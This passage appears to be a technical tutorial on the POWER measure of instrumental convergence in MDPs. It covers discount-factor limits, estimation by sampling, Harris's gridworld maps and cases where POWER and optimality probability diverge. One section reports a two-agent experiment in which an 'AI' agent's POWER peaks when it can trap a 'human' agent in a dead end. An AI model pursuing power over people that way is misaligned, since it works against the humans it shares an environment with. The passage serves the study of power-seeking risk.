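No policy can do better than collecting the largest reward at every step, so Turner and colleagues conclude that POWER is at most the expected value of the largest reward in the environment. A state's POWER reaches this maximum if the agent can get from that state to any state in one step with certainty and every state has a self-loop, because the agent can then go straight to the best state and stay there. With five states and uniform IID rewards, the maximum is 5/6.

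Under IID reward, the minimum POWER is the mean reward, as Turner showed in the 2020 draft. This is because an agent that didn't know its reward function would expect the mean, and learning the reward function can't lower its expected value. Terminal states have this minimum POWER, and so does any state from which the agent never has a choice. For example, under uniform rewards, the start of a fixed one-way route through a hundred rooms has a POWER of 1/2, the same as a single room the agent can't leave.

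These limits help interpret a single value. In the five-state world, POWER must be between 0.5 and 0.833, so the right state's 0.667 is halfway up the range, and the left state's 0.588 at γ = 0.9 is about a quarter of the way up. In a world of 99 states, the maximum would be 0.99, and 0.667 would be only about a third of the way up.

Without IID reward, POWER has a weaker lower limit, the smallest mean reward of any state. Under the earlier distribution that puts all the reward in the terminal state, the left and right states have a POWER of 0 and the terminal state has a POWER of 1, the maximum for that distribution.

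## What POWER means at a discount factor of zero and of one

The POWER formula is undefined when γ is exactly 0 or 1. At γ = 0, the optimal value of a state is just its current reward, R(s), so the formula reduces to 0/0. At γ = 1, the factor 1−γ is zero and the optimal value is generally infinite. Turner therefore defines POWER at each end as its limit as γ approaches that end. At zero, the limit is the best reward the agent can expect on its next step, averaged over goals. At one, it is the best average reward per step that the agent can sustain forever, also averaged over goals.

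### Why the limits exist

POWER is Lipschitz continuous in γ (Lemma 5.3 of the 2021 paper), meaning that there is a constant L such that changing γ by an amount δ changes POWER by at most Lδ. POWER therefore cannot grow without bound or keep oscillating as γ approaches zero or one, and it has a limit at each.

The proof starts with a single policy. Its discounted visit counts are entries of the inverse of I − γP, where P is the policy's transition matrix. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, use Cramer's rule to show that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and the same argument works for visit counts. A count is never more than 1/(1−γ), so the ratio can become infinite only at γ = 1, and no faster than 1/(1−γ) does. Multiplying it by 1−γ therefore keeps it finite. For example, when the robot shuttles between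 dock and corridor, its count for the dock is 1/(1−γ²), which is infinite at γ = 1, but multiplying by 1−γ gives 1/(1+γ), which falls smoothly from 1 to 1/2 as γ goes from 0 to 1.

After this cancellation, the denominator is nonzero for every γ from 0 to 1 inclusive, so the slope of the ratio has a finite bound. Because a finite MDP has finitely many states and deterministic policies, we can take the largest of their bounds. Lemma E.40 thus bounds the slope of any policy's normalized value, which is 1−γ times its value, by a constant K times the sum of the absolute rewards. Since the reward distribution has bounded support, a single constant L bounds the slope for every policy and every goal.

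POWER takes the maximum of these normalized values over policies, then averages the maxima over goals. If none of several curves can change by more than Lδ, neither can their maximum, nor an average of such maxima. POWER's slope therefore has the same bound, so its limits exist as the discount factor approaches zero and one.

The lemma also implies that POWER at a given γ is within L(1−γ) of its limit at one, but L depends on the environment and can be large. Suppose a one-way passage of a hundred forced steps leads to the earlier example's right state, whose POWER is 2/3 at every discount factor. With uniform IID rewards, a result in Turner's 2020 draft gives the start of the passage a POWER of (1−γ¹⁰⁰) × 1/2 + γ¹⁰⁰ × 2/3. This is 2/3 in the limit but 0.561 at γ = 0.99, so a calculation at 0.99 can be a poor approximation of the limit.

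### At zero: the best next reward

The successor-state form of POWER has no division by γ, so we can set γ to 0 directly. The optimal value of a successor state s′ is then just R(s′), and

POWER_D(s, 0) = E[max over actions of E[R(s′)]].

At a discount factor of zero, if moves are deterministic and rewards are uniform and IID, the agent gets the highest of k independent reward draws, where k is the number of successor states. POWER is then k/(k+1). The current state counts as a successor if it has a self-loop, and two actions that lead to the same state count once. States beyond the successors don't affect POWER, so a dead end adds as much as a state that leads to many others.

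In the earlier three-state example, the left and right states each have two successors and a POWER of 2/3 at γ = 0, although the right state offers better prospects later.

Unreliable moves lower POWER. Suppose the floor at the robot's dock is slippery, so that an attempt to leave succeeds with probability 0.8. If the dock's reward is a and the corridor's is c, staying gives a next reward of a, and trying to leave gives 0.2a + 0.8c on average. When c is larger than a, trying to leave is better by 0.8(c − a). On average over goals, POWER is 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/6 = 0.633, compared with 0.667 on a dry floor.

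An agent with γ exactly 0 wouldn't care which action it took, because the only reward it values is the one it already has. POWER at zero instead describes an agent with γ just above 0, for which the next reward matters more than all later rewards combined.

### At one: the best long-run average

When the robot walks from the dock to the workshop, its shares of discounted time are 1−γ for the dock, (1−γ)γ for the corridor and γ² for the workshop. As γ approaches 1, these shares approach 0, 0 and 1. If the robot instead shuttles between the dock and the corridor, both of their shares approach 1/2. These limits, which Turner calls recurrent state distributions, are the shares of time that the policy spends in each state over an unlimited future. They exist even though the shuttling robot keeps alternating, with the dock on even steps and the corridor on odd ones.

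If we write d(s′) for the long-run frequency of state s′ under a policy, then

POWER_D(s, 1) = E[max over policies of the sum of d(s′)R(s′) over all states s′].

The sum is the policy's average reward per step, or gain. Turner proves that we can take the limit for each policy before choosing the best one, as this formula does.

In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, an agent following a deterministic policy eventually enters a cycle. The agent must eventually return to a state it has already visited, and because the policy always takes the same action in the same state, the agent then repeats everything it did since its last visit. Staying in one state counts as a cycle of length one. The gain is the mean reward around the cycle, and the states the agent passes through on the way to it have a frequency of zero.

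The early rewards vanish because of how they enter the value. Dewanto and Gallagher give an expansion that goes back to Blackwell:

value = gain/(1−γ) + bias + a remainder that approaches 0 as γ approaches 1.

The bias is roughly the total amount by which the early rewards exceed the gain or fall short of it. With the robot's original goal, walking to the workshop has a gain of 1. The robot collects 0.5 at the dock and 0 in the corridor, so it falls short by 0.5 and then by 1, and its bias is −1.5. At γ = 0.9 the expansion gives 10 − 1.5 + 0.1 = 8.6, the value found earlier. Multiplying by 1−γ leaves the gain unchanged but shrinks the bias term to −0.15 at γ = 0.9, to −0.015 at γ = 0.99, and to zero in the limit as γ approaches 1. The bias term also shrinks to zero for any other finite delay, however long.

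With uniform IID rewards, the dock's POWER at γ = 1 is 67/96, or about 0.698. This is the average value of the best of three options: staying at the dock, ending in the workshop, or shuttling between the dock and the corridor forever and collecting the mean of their rewards. The corridor has the same POWER because the robot has the same three options there. The workshop's POWER is 1/2.

### POWER along a path

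The dock and corridor illustrate theorem 17 of the 2020 draft. In a deterministic environment, if an agent can get from state s to state s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ at γ = 1, because the agent can travel to s′ and continue from there without the journey affecting its long-run average reward. The inequality is strict exactly when the agent can reach some cycle from s that it can't reach from s′. Two states that can reach each other therefore have equal POWER.

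Turner stated the theorem for IID reward, but the argument for the weak inequality works for each goal separately. The weak inequality therefore holds for any bounded reward distribution, including one that strongly favours s′.

So in a deterministic environment, an agent at γ = 1 can keep or lose POWER but never gain it. This is odd if we think of power as something people accumulate. At this limit, a founder who could build an empire over fifty years already has all the POWER the empire would bring. A power-seeking action in such an environment is one that gives up less POWER than the alternative. At lower discount factors, POWER can rise along a path, as it does for an agent walking down the hundred-step passage.

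When moves are random, a state that has only a chance of reaching s′ can have less POWER than s′. Suppose a state's only action leads with equal probability to the right state or to a terminal state. Its POWER at γ = 1 is the average of 2/3 and 1/2, or 0.583, which is less than the right state's. The 2021 paper contains a version of the result for this case, which says that at γ = 1, a state's POWER is at least the highest expected POWER of the next state under any action. An agent can therefore gain POWER by luck, as it does here if it reaches the right state, but no action increases its POWER on average.

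### Two graphs that the ends rank oppositely

Two small deterministic environments each have eleven states and uniform IID rewards. In the first, the agent starts in a lobby with nine exits to nine different rooms, and every room's only exit leads to the same terminal state. In the second, the agent starts in a tunnel whose only exit leads to a junction, and the junction has nine exits to nine different terminal states.

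At γ = 0, the lobby has a POWER of 9/10 because the agent can pick the best of nine rooms. The tunnel has only one successor state, so its POWER is 1/2. At γ = 1, the lobby's POWER is 1/2 because the agent always ends in the same terminal state, which has an average reward of 1/2. The tunnel's POWER is 9/10 because from there the agent can end in the best of nine terminal states.

| State | Successor states | POWER at γ = 0 | Long-run choices | POWER at γ = 1 |
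|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 9 | 0.900 | One terminal state | 0.500 |
| Tunnel | 1 | 0.500 | Nine terminal states | 0.900 |
| Left state | 2 | 0.667 | Stay, or alternate with its neighbour | 0.583 |
| Right state | 2 | 0.667 | Stay, or move to its neighbour | 0.667 |
| Robot's dock | 2 | 0.667 | Dock, workshop, or shuttling | 0.698 |

Both rankings of the lobby and the tunnel are correct. An agent that cares only about its next reward is better off in the lobby, while one that cares only about its long-run average reward is better off in the tunnel. The order of these two states changes at γ = 1/2, so a claim that one state has more POWER than another must specify the discount factor.

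### Terminal states are not points

POWER at γ = 1 is the expected size of the best reward an agent can reach, not the number of outcomes it can bring about. With many options, the best reward is already close to the maximum, so more options raise POWER only slightly. A tenth terminal state at the end of the tunnel would raise the number of outcomes by 11 per cent, but it would raise POWER only from 9/10 to 10/11, an increase of about 0.009. Going from ten to a million would add less than 0.091. Optimality probability is more like a count, since with continuous IID rewards each of ten terminal states is the best place to end for a tenth of goals.

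The common description of POWER at γ = 1 as control over "long-run outcomes" is right only if an outcome means a time average. If an agent must alternate between two rooms forever, its average reward for each goal is the mean of the two rooms' rewards, and its POWER is 1/2, the same as in a single locked room. If the agent can choose between two such cycles, with four different rooms in all, its POWER is the expected value of the better mean, which is 37/60, or about 0.617. With a choice between two terminal states, POWER is about 0.667, and with a choice among four it is 0.8.

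Longer cycles add even less. The mean of a hundred independent uniform rewards is nearly always close to 1/2, so an agent choosing between two cycles of a hundred rooms has a POWER of only about 0.516. If all the rooms in a cycle shared one reward instead of having independent rewards, its POWER would be 0.667 again.

If an action leads with equal probability to one of two terminal rooms, the expected long-run frequency of each room is 1/2, as in the two-room cycle. POWER before the move is the same in both cases, even though the agent will stay in one room forever in the first case and keep changing rooms in the second.

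A reward that the agent collects only once also has no effect on a time average. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 when a bridge opens, which can happen only once, and 0 at all other times. At γ = 1, every policy has a gain of 0 under this goal, whether or not it builds the bridge. If the goal instead gives a reward of 1 in every state where the bridge is standing, a policy that builds a lasting bridge has a gain of 1. Modelling one-off achievements with POWER at this limit therefore requires rewarding the states that follow them.

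### Average-reward and Blackwell optimality

Researchers use two main standards for the best policy when γ is close to 1. An average-optimal policy has the highest possible gain from every state. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that this standard ignores all reward collected in any finite period. A Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal at every discount factor from some threshold up to 1. Every Blackwell-optimal policy is average-optimal, but the reverse isn't true.

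All nine of the lobby's exits are average-optimal for every goal because they lead to the same terminal state. Only the exit through the room with the highest reward is Blackwell-optimal, because the agent does better by taking it for any γ between 0 and 1.

A Blackwell-optimal policy always exists in a finite MDP. The value of a policy at each state is a ratio of polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is therefore also a ratio of polynomials, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ. Because there are finitely many states and pairs of policies, no two policies' values cross once γ is close enough to 1. A policy that is optimal at such a γ remains optimal all the way to 1.

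Several standards lie between these two. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) describes bias optimality, which compares policies with the highest gain by their early rewards. Suppose three routes lead to the same terminal room, each through two other rooms. The rewards along the routes are 0 then 0, 0 then 1, and 1 then 0. All three are average-optimal. The second and third are also bias-optimal, because their early rewards both total 1. Only the third is Blackwell-optimal, because an earlier reward is worth more for any γ below 1. Further levels of comparison can follow bias, and *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) defines Blackwell-optimal policies as those that are optimal at every level.

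*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this kind of tie-breaking in practice. It uses Blackwell optimality to formalise the aim of choosing, among the most accurate policies, the one with the shortest responses.

POWER at γ = 1 is the highest gain achievable for each goal, averaged over goals. A Blackwell-optimal policy attains the same gain as any other average-optimal policy. If the agent took the first route instead of the third, it would lose some early reward, but its POWER would not change. The lobby's POWER is also 1/2 at γ = 1 whether or not the agent picks the best room on the way.

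The distinction matters more when a claim is about which actions are optimal. Turner's 2020 draft describes the behaviour of Blackwell-optimal policies, while the main theorems about γ = 1 in the 2021 paper concern average-optimal ones. The 2021 paper also defines a set of optimal policies at γ = 1 as the limit of the optimal sets at lower discount factors, and these are the Blackwell-optimal policies. Each exit from the lobby is optimal for one ninth of goals under that definition, but for all goals under the average-reward definition.

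*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reviews and improves the known bounds on how close to 1 the discount factor must be, for a single goal, before every discounted-optimal policy meets one of these standards. The bounds apply to problems with whole-number rewards and rational transition probabilities. For a deterministic environment with n states and a largest absolute reward of W, an older result shows that a horizon 1/(1−γ) above 8Wn³ is enough for average-reward optimality. With eleven states and rewards up to 10, that means a horizon of about 106,000 steps. Blackwell optimality can require a far longer horizon, which in some stochastic environments grows roughly as 2 to the power n/3.

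No such threshold covers all the goals in a continuous reward distribution. At any γ below 1, there are some goals for which the workshop is worth so little more than the dock that the robot should stay at the dock. Staying is then optimal at that discount factor but isn't average-optimal. The limit of POWER still exists, because the proportion of such goals shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. The loss from each also shrinks. For example, if the dock is worth 0.999 and the workshop 1, a robot that stays at the dock forever loses an average of only 0.001 per step.

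## Estimating POWER by computer and reading the results

The environments so far were small enough to solve by hand, because the goals fell into a few groups and each had an obvious best policy. A maze with a few dozen cells has too many groups to list, so we estimate POWER by drawing reward functions at random, solving the maze for each one, and averaging the results.

### The procedure

For a discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1:

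1. Draw a reward function. Under IID reward, this means one random number for each state.
2. Find the optimal value of every state by value iteration.
3. Subtract each state's own reward from its optimal value and multiply the result by (1−γ)/γ.
4. Repeat with new reward functions, and average the results for each state.

Value iteration applies the Bellman equation repeatedly. We start by setting each state's value to its reward. In each sweep, we replace every state's value with its reward plus γ times the highest expected value of the next state, using the values from the previous sweep. After k sweeps, a state's value is the highest expected discounted reward over the current step and the next k steps.

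If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the later rewards we left out add up to at most γᵏ⁺¹/(1−γ). Rescaling multiplies this by (1−γ)/γ, so the error in POWER after k sweeps is at most γᵏ. The missing rewards can't be negative, so stopping early can only lower the estimate.

| Discount factor | Sweeps for an error of at most 0.0001 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 88 |
| 0.99 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 9,206 |

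Many programs instead stop when no value changes by more than some tolerance in a sweep. If we apply the tolerance to the unscaled values, it also bounds the error in POWER, because the factors of 1−γ cancel. If we apply it to the rescaled values, the error can be as large as γ/(1−γ) times the tolerance, or 99 times at γ = 0.99.

Sampling is the other source of error. For any one goal, the rescaled value is a weighted average of rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality therefore implies that the average of N independent samples misses the true mean by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2Nε²). About 18,400 samples are enough to keep the error within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, as does keeping the same error when rewards range from −1 to 1. These figures are for a single state. Keeping all 220 cells of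 a grid within 0.01 at once, with the same confidence, takes about 45,400 samples by the same inequality.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible spread of results, but the actual spread is usually much smaller. The best of three uniform rewards has a standard deviation of 0.19, so about 1,440 samples are enough. For the best of 31, the standard deviation is 0.03 and about 35 samples are enough. It therefore makes sense to calculate a standard error from the samples.

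At γ = 0.99, solving 18,400 reward functions with 917 sweeps each takes about 17 million sweeps. On a 220-cell grid with five actions per cell, that is roughly 19 billion look-ups, which compiled code on a laptop can do in minutes. Reaching the same precision at γ = 0.5 takes about 260,000 sweeps.

Before trusting a program on a large grid, we can test it on the three-state example, where POWER should be 1/2 at the terminal state, (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ) at the left state and 2/3 at the right state. If we forget to subtract the current reward or to divide by γ, the program will get at least one of these values wrong at γ = 0.5.

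### Using the same goals for every state

For each sampled reward function, value iteration computes the optimal value of every state at once. We should therefore compare states on the same samples rather than draw a separate batch for each. Sharing samples can make a very large difference to the comparison when γ is close to 1.

Take a row of three cells with uniform IID rewards, where the agent can stay put or move to an adjacent cell. From the middle cell it can reach any cell in one step and stay there, so its POWER is 3/4 at every discount factor. An end cell has less because the best cell may be two steps away, at the other end. Working through the cases gives a gap of

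(1−γ)/8 − (1−γ)²/24.

The last two columns of the table show how many reward functions it takes to measure this gap with a standard error one tenth the size of the gap.

| Discount factor | POWER at the end | POWER in the middle | Gap | Separate samples, per cell | Shared samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6979 | 0.7500 | 0.0521 | 2,900 | 360 |
| 0.9 | 0.7379 | 0.7500 | 0.0121 | 51,000 | 330 |
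| 0.99 | 0.7488 | 0.7500 | 0.0012 | 4,800,000 | 330 |

Most of the variation between samples comes from how high the best reward is. When both cells are evaluated on the same samples, a high best reward raises both results by nearly the same amount, so its effect mostly cancels when we subtract one from the other. With separate batches it doesn't cancel, and the random error soon exceeds the difference between the cells.

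The same thing happens in larger environments. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1−γ. This limit also holds for each reward function separately, so the two states' results on a shared sample differ by at most 1−γ. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 shared samples are enough to measure the difference in POWER to within a tenth of 1−γ with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the discount factor. With separate samples, the number needed grows roughly as 1/(1−γ)².

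Shared samples also help when we estimate POWER at several discount factors. If we draw new random rewards for each value of γ, a state's estimated POWER can dip and recover as γ rises even when its true POWER does not.

### POWER on gridworlds

Harris used this method, with Simon Suo's help on the code and concepts, to map a single agent's POWER on several gridworlds. In each one, the agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Harris drew each cell's reward independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and used value iteration to find the best policy for each sampled reward function.

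On the smallest grid, three cells by three, POWER is highest at the centre, which is at most two steps from every other cell, and lowest in the corners, each four steps from the opposite corner. As γ approaches 0, the successor-state formula gives a POWER of 5/6 for the centre, 4/5 for the edge cells and 3/4 for the corners.

The second environment is a maze in a seven-by-seven frame. At γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and it was about the same at all cells of each kind. At γ = 0, a cell with k successors, including itself, has a POWER of k/(k+1). This formula predicts the levels without sampling: 2/3 for a dead end, 3/4 for a corridor cell and 4/5 for a junction of three passages. At γ = 0.01, each value is higher by less than 0.004, because rewards after the next step have a total weight of only 0.01.

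At γ = 0.99, POWER instead peaked at a few cells near the middle of the maze, and junctions far from the middle lost their advantage. Harris compares two junctions with the same number of exits. One is at least ten steps from the far corner, while the other is within seven steps of every cell. They have about equal POWER for a short-sighted agent, but the more central one has more for a far-sighted agent. An animation of the maze at discount factors from 0.01 to 0.99 shows the peak moving from the local junctions to the centre.

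The largest grid has 220 cells and is shaped like a robot's face. Local features again dominated at the low discount factor, and longer distances mattered more at 0.99. The post gives the low discount factor as 0.1 in one place and 0.01 in another. The difference matters to anyone trying to reproduce the numbers, because a dead end's POWER can be up to 0.033 above 2/3 at γ = 0.1, but only up to 0.003 above it at γ = 0.01.

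The post reports neither the number of sampled reward functions nor any error bars. The omission hardly matters for the maze with a short-sighted agent, where a junction's POWER is at least 0.04 higher than a corridor cell's. But at γ = 0.99, adjacent cells differ by at most 0.01, so a map made from separate samples for each cell could easily be mostly noise. The broad pattern is still believable because it agrees with the theory at both ends of the range and appeared on grids of different sizes.

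### Does POWER concentrate as γ rises?

Harris concludes that instrumental value concentrates in fewer central states as the agent's planning horizon grows. The evidence is a series of heat maps in which yellow marks the highest POWER in the frame and dark blue the lowest. Each frame has its own colour scale, according to a footnote to the animation, so a frame in which POWER varies by 0.001 has as much contrast as one in which it varies by 0.1.

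The three-cell row shows how misleading this can be. At any γ below 1, the middle cell would be yellow and the ends dark blue, even though the difference in their POWER shrinks from 0.083 at γ = 0.01 to 0.0012 at γ = 0.99.

In absolute terms, POWER spreads out more evenly as γ approaches 1. If the agent can get from any cell to any other and stay there, every cell has the same POWER at γ = 1. With n cells and uniform IID rewards, that value is n/(n+1), or 0.9 for the three-by-three grid and 0.995 for the 220 cells. Just below γ = 1, the POWER of a cell is approximately

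n/(n+1) − (1−γ) × B,

where B is the total reward that the agent expects to forgo on its way to the best cell, compared with being there from the next step. B is small for central cells and large for remote ones. Rescaling the colours removes the factor 1−γ, so the map near γ = 1 is a map of B.

B doesn't depend on γ, so the coloured pattern settles as γ approaches 1 and can't keep shrinking to fewer and fewer cells. The animation does show the ranking change, as junctions that were nearly tied at low γ separate according to how far they are from everything else. Harris says in a footnote that the claims are about relative POWER at a given horizon, and with that qualification they are reasonable. A clearer test would report the frame's range of POWER at each discount factor and the number of cells in the top tenth of that range.

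The distinction matters because Harris suggests that concentration might lead far-sighted agents to compete for the few best positions, while warning that experiments with one agent can't settle this. At γ = 0.99, an agent pushed one cell away from the centre loses at most 0.01 of POWER if it can step back. A short-sighted agent pushed off a junction loses much more.

Harris and Simon Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, put two agents with unrelated goals in a maze with 31 open cells. One agent, representing a human, learned its policies first, and the other, representing a powerful AI, then learned the best response to them. When the agents could pass through each other, the correlation between their POWER across all joint positions was about −0.54 at γ = 0.1 and −0.32 at γ = 0.99. The longer horizon made their interests less opposed, the reverse of what we would expect from the concentration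 argument. These figures use a two-agent version of the POWER definition, so they aren't directly comparable with the single-agent maps.

When the agents could not occupy the same cell, the correlation was about −0.45 at both discount factors. This rule increased the opposition between the far-sighted agents. The AI's POWER was highest where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, an effect that Harris and Suo noticed only at discount factors above about 0.9. So the extra conflict at long horizons seems to have come from this opportunity to trap the human rather than from a general contest for the centre.

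### Does POWER always increase with γ?

A state's POWER can fall as γ increases. The left state's POWER, for example, falls from 2/3 near γ = 0 to 7/12 near γ = 1. In another footnote, Harris says that absolute POWER always increases with the planning horizon, because optimal value does, and because a far-sighted agent can consider more options than a short-sighted one. This reasoning applies to the value before rescaling, since with rewards between 0 and 1, a larger γ gives every future reward at least as much weight and the discounted total can't fall. After rescaling, giving more weight to later rewards means giving less to earlier ones.

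In Harris's gridworlds, POWER can't fall as the discount factor rises, because the agent can stay put in any cell. A far-sighted agent can match the results of a shorter horizon by pausing at random just often enough, so its best policy must do at least as well.

A small change to the rules can make the claim false. Consider a plus-shaped grid of five cells where the agent has to move at every step. Starting from the centre, it alternates between the best of the four arms and the centre. The centre's POWER is (4/5 + γ/2)/(1+γ), which falls from 0.8 to 0.65 as γ goes from 0 to 1. If the agent can stay put, the centre's POWER is 5/6 at every discount factor. Gridworld programs differ on whether staying is allowed and whether walking into a wall counts as staying, so we need to check both rules before comparing results from two programs.

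### Available software

Gladstone AI, the company Harris co-founded, has released the code for these experiments as POWERplay. It estimates POWER for one or more agents through a Python interface, and users can define their own environments and policies. It can also reproduce every figure in Harris's series of posts. The download is about 500 MB because it includes the results of earlier runs, which users can compare with their own. Gladstone AI expects that a graduate student with some Python experience can start reproducing the experiments within an hour.

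Turner and colleagues point to a separate program that computes POWER and optimality probability for small deterministic environments when rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. It is useful for checking a sampling program on environments too complicated to work out by hand.

A commenter asked whether a baby would have more power than an adult on this definition, since every decision in a finite life closes off some options. Harris agreed with the reasoning and proposed testing it by sending the agent to an inescapable "death" state after a fixed number of turns. The states would have to record the number of turns left, so a 31-cell maze with a 50-turn life would need 1,551 states. The result would depend largely on γ. At γ = 1, every life ends in the same terminal state, so with uniform rewards the baby and the adult would both have a POWER of 1/2. Their POWER could differ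 only at lower discount factors.

### What to report with a POWER value

Other people can check and compare POWER values only if the report gives:

- the states, actions and transition probabilities, including whether the agent can stay put;
- the reward distribution, with its range and any dependence between states;
- the discount factor, or which limit the value represents;
- the exact formula, including whether it subtracts the current reward and divides by γ;
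- the method used to solve each reward function, and its stopping rule;
- the number of sampled reward functions, and whether all states and discount factors shared them;
- standard errors, calculated on the differences when the claim is about which state has more POWER;
- the highest and lowest values in each heat map, if the colours are rescaled.

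## When higher POWER does not make an action more likely to be optimal

An action that leads to more POWER can be optimal for fewer goals than an alternative. POWER measures how well placed an agent would be if it didn't yet know its goal, but where agents that know their goals will go depends on how many goals make each action optimal. People often want to predict this from a map of POWER, and the prediction can be wrong.

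### Two ways to compare actions

The 2021 paper defines the optimality probability of an action, at a given state and discount factor, as the probability that a reward function drawn from the distribution has at least one optimal policy that takes the action in that state. At γ = 0 and γ = 1, the paper uses the limits of the sets of optimal policies.

An action counts as optimal if at least one optimal policy takes it, so tied actions all count, and the probabilities can add up to more than one. Ties rarely matter with continuous rewards. In his 2019 draft, Turner proves that in a deterministic environment with continuously distributed rewards and γ strictly between 0 and 1, almost every goal has a single best set of visit counts from each state.

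In the paper, one action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have higher expected POWER. An action can therefore be power-seeking compared with one alternative but not another.

Under IID reward, the successor with more POWER also has the higher average optimal value, so an agent that had to choose its first action before learning its goal would do best, on average, to take the power-seeking one. This does not guarantee that most goals would favour that action once the agent knew its goal.

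### A detour with more POWER

Proposition B.1 of the 2021 paper uses a small deterministic graph to show that higher POWER does not always make an action more likely to be optimal. From S, the agent goes to A or B. At A, it can stay or go to B. From B, it must go to one of two terminal states, C or D. Turner used the same kind of example in his earlier drafts to warn that agents don't always head for the state with the most POWER.

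With uniform IID rewards and γ = 1, A has a POWER of 3/4, because an agent there can end up in the best of A, C and D. B has a POWER of 2/3, because an agent there can end up only in C or D. But going to A is optimal for only a third of goals, because the agent should go straight to B if C or D has the highest of the three rewards.

We can work out the same graph at every discount factor. Let a, b, c and d be the rewards of A, B, C and D. After rescaling, going to B is worth

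Z = (1−γ)b + γ × (the larger of c and d),

and staying at A forever is worth a. Going to A for a while and then on to B is worth something between a and Z, so it is never strictly better than both. Going to A is therefore optimal exactly when a is at least Z. Since a is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability of this is 1 minus the average of Z, or 1/2 − γ/6.

An agent already at A can collect the larger of a and Z, so A's POWER is the average of that maximum. For uniform a, this is (1 + E[Z²])/2, and E[Z²] works out as 1/3 + γ²/6. Hence

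- POWER(A) = 2/3 + γ²/12;
- POWER(B) = 2/3.

| Discount factor | POWER(A) | POWER(B) | Going to A is optimal | Going to B is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.688 | 0.667 | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| 0.9 | 0.734 | 0.667 | 0.350 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

The two measures start equal and diverge as γ rises. A larger graph can make the split in probabilities as uneven as we like. If B leads to 99 terminal states instead of two, then at γ = 1 A has a POWER of 100/101 and B has 99/100, but going to A is optimal for only 1 per cent of goals.

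The last row of the table uses the limit definition of optimal policies at γ = 1, under which the detour through A is not optimal because it delays the better reward. Under the average-reward definition, going to B is optimal for two thirds of goals, while going to A is optimal for all of them, because the agent can stay at A if A is best and move on otherwise. The action leading to more POWER is then also optimal more often, so anyone quoting this counterexample at γ = 1 should say which definition they are using.

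Ties also affect the probabilities if rewards are discrete. In the 2019 draft, Turner analyzes a graph that matches this one except that it lacks the move from A to B. With uniform rewards, he gets the same 1/2 − γ/6 for A. If each reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, he gets 10/24 for any discount factor, with each tie split equally among the tied courses of action. Under the 2021 definition, which counts a tie for both sides, the probabilities are 9/16 for A and 11/16 for B.

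### Reassigning the rewards

The disagreement does not depend on the rewards being IID. Proposition B.4 shows that it persists when we compare all the ways of reassigning the rewards, as the main theorems of the 2021 paper do. An action can seek more POWER under most reassignments without being optimal more often under most of them.

The same graph illustrates this at γ = 1. Suppose the five states have independent rewards, four of them uniform and the fifth with density 2x, which favours high values and has a mean of 2/3. The results depend on which state gets the better distribution.

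| State with the better distribution | POWER(A) | POWER(B) | Going to A is optimal | Going to B is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.667 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C or D | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| S or B | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

A has more POWER than B in every row, but going to A is never optimal more often than going to B. If the rewards favoured A more strongly, going to A would be optimal more often. But swapping the rewards of A and C would then make going to B optimal more often, so going to A cannot be optimal more often under most reassignments of the rewards.

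### Options the agent would not use

A state's POWER describes what an agent can do once it is there. From A, the agent can move to B, and A's POWER includes the value of doing so. But an agent at S that wants to reach C or D has no reason to visit A first.

Deleting the move from A to B makes A a terminal state and lowers its POWER at γ = 1 from 3/4 to 1/2. Its optimality probability stays at 1/3, because an agent starting at S wouldn't use that move. Going through A to reach B is not strictly best under any goal.

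Turner calls a course of action dominated if it is never strictly best for any goal. In the 2020 draft, he recalculates the POWER of each successor state using only the courses of action that aren't dominated from the starting state. The only one left at A is staying put, so A's POWER becomes 1/2, while B's remains 2/3. The ranking then agrees with the optimality probabilities.

His 2019 draft explains the difference in terms of where an agent starts. If we could drop an agent into any state before drawing its goal, we should choose the state with the most POWER. An agent that starts from a fixed state and knows its goal may have a more direct route to it. In the graph, S and A have the same two successors, A and B, and therefore the same POWER. Going to A preserves the agent's POWER. Going to B reduces it, but for most goals the agent has no use for the POWER it loses.

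This correction is not enough at low discount factors. As γ approaches 0, the restricted scores are still 1/2 and 2/3, even though A and B are each optimal for half of the goals.

### The reward on arrival

The remaining mismatch comes from the successor's own reward. When an agent moves to a state s′, its rescaled return for a particular goal is

(1−γ)R(s′) + γ × (rescaled value of everything after s′).

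POWER(s′) is the average of the quantity in brackets, which excludes R(s′). But an agent one step earlier can still choose whether to collect that reward. At γ = 0.01, R(s′) has 99 per cent of the weight in that decision, and POWER(s′) reflects only the other 1 per cent.

Suppose an agent can enter a hall with nine exits, each to a different terminal room, or a porch with one exit to a tenth terminal room. With uniform IID rewards, the hall has a POWER of 0.9 and the porch has 0.5, at every discount factor.

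| Discount factor | Entering the hall is optimal | Entering the porch is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.543 | 0.457 |
| 0.5 | 0.776 | 0.224 |
| 0.9 | 0.896 | 0.104 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 |

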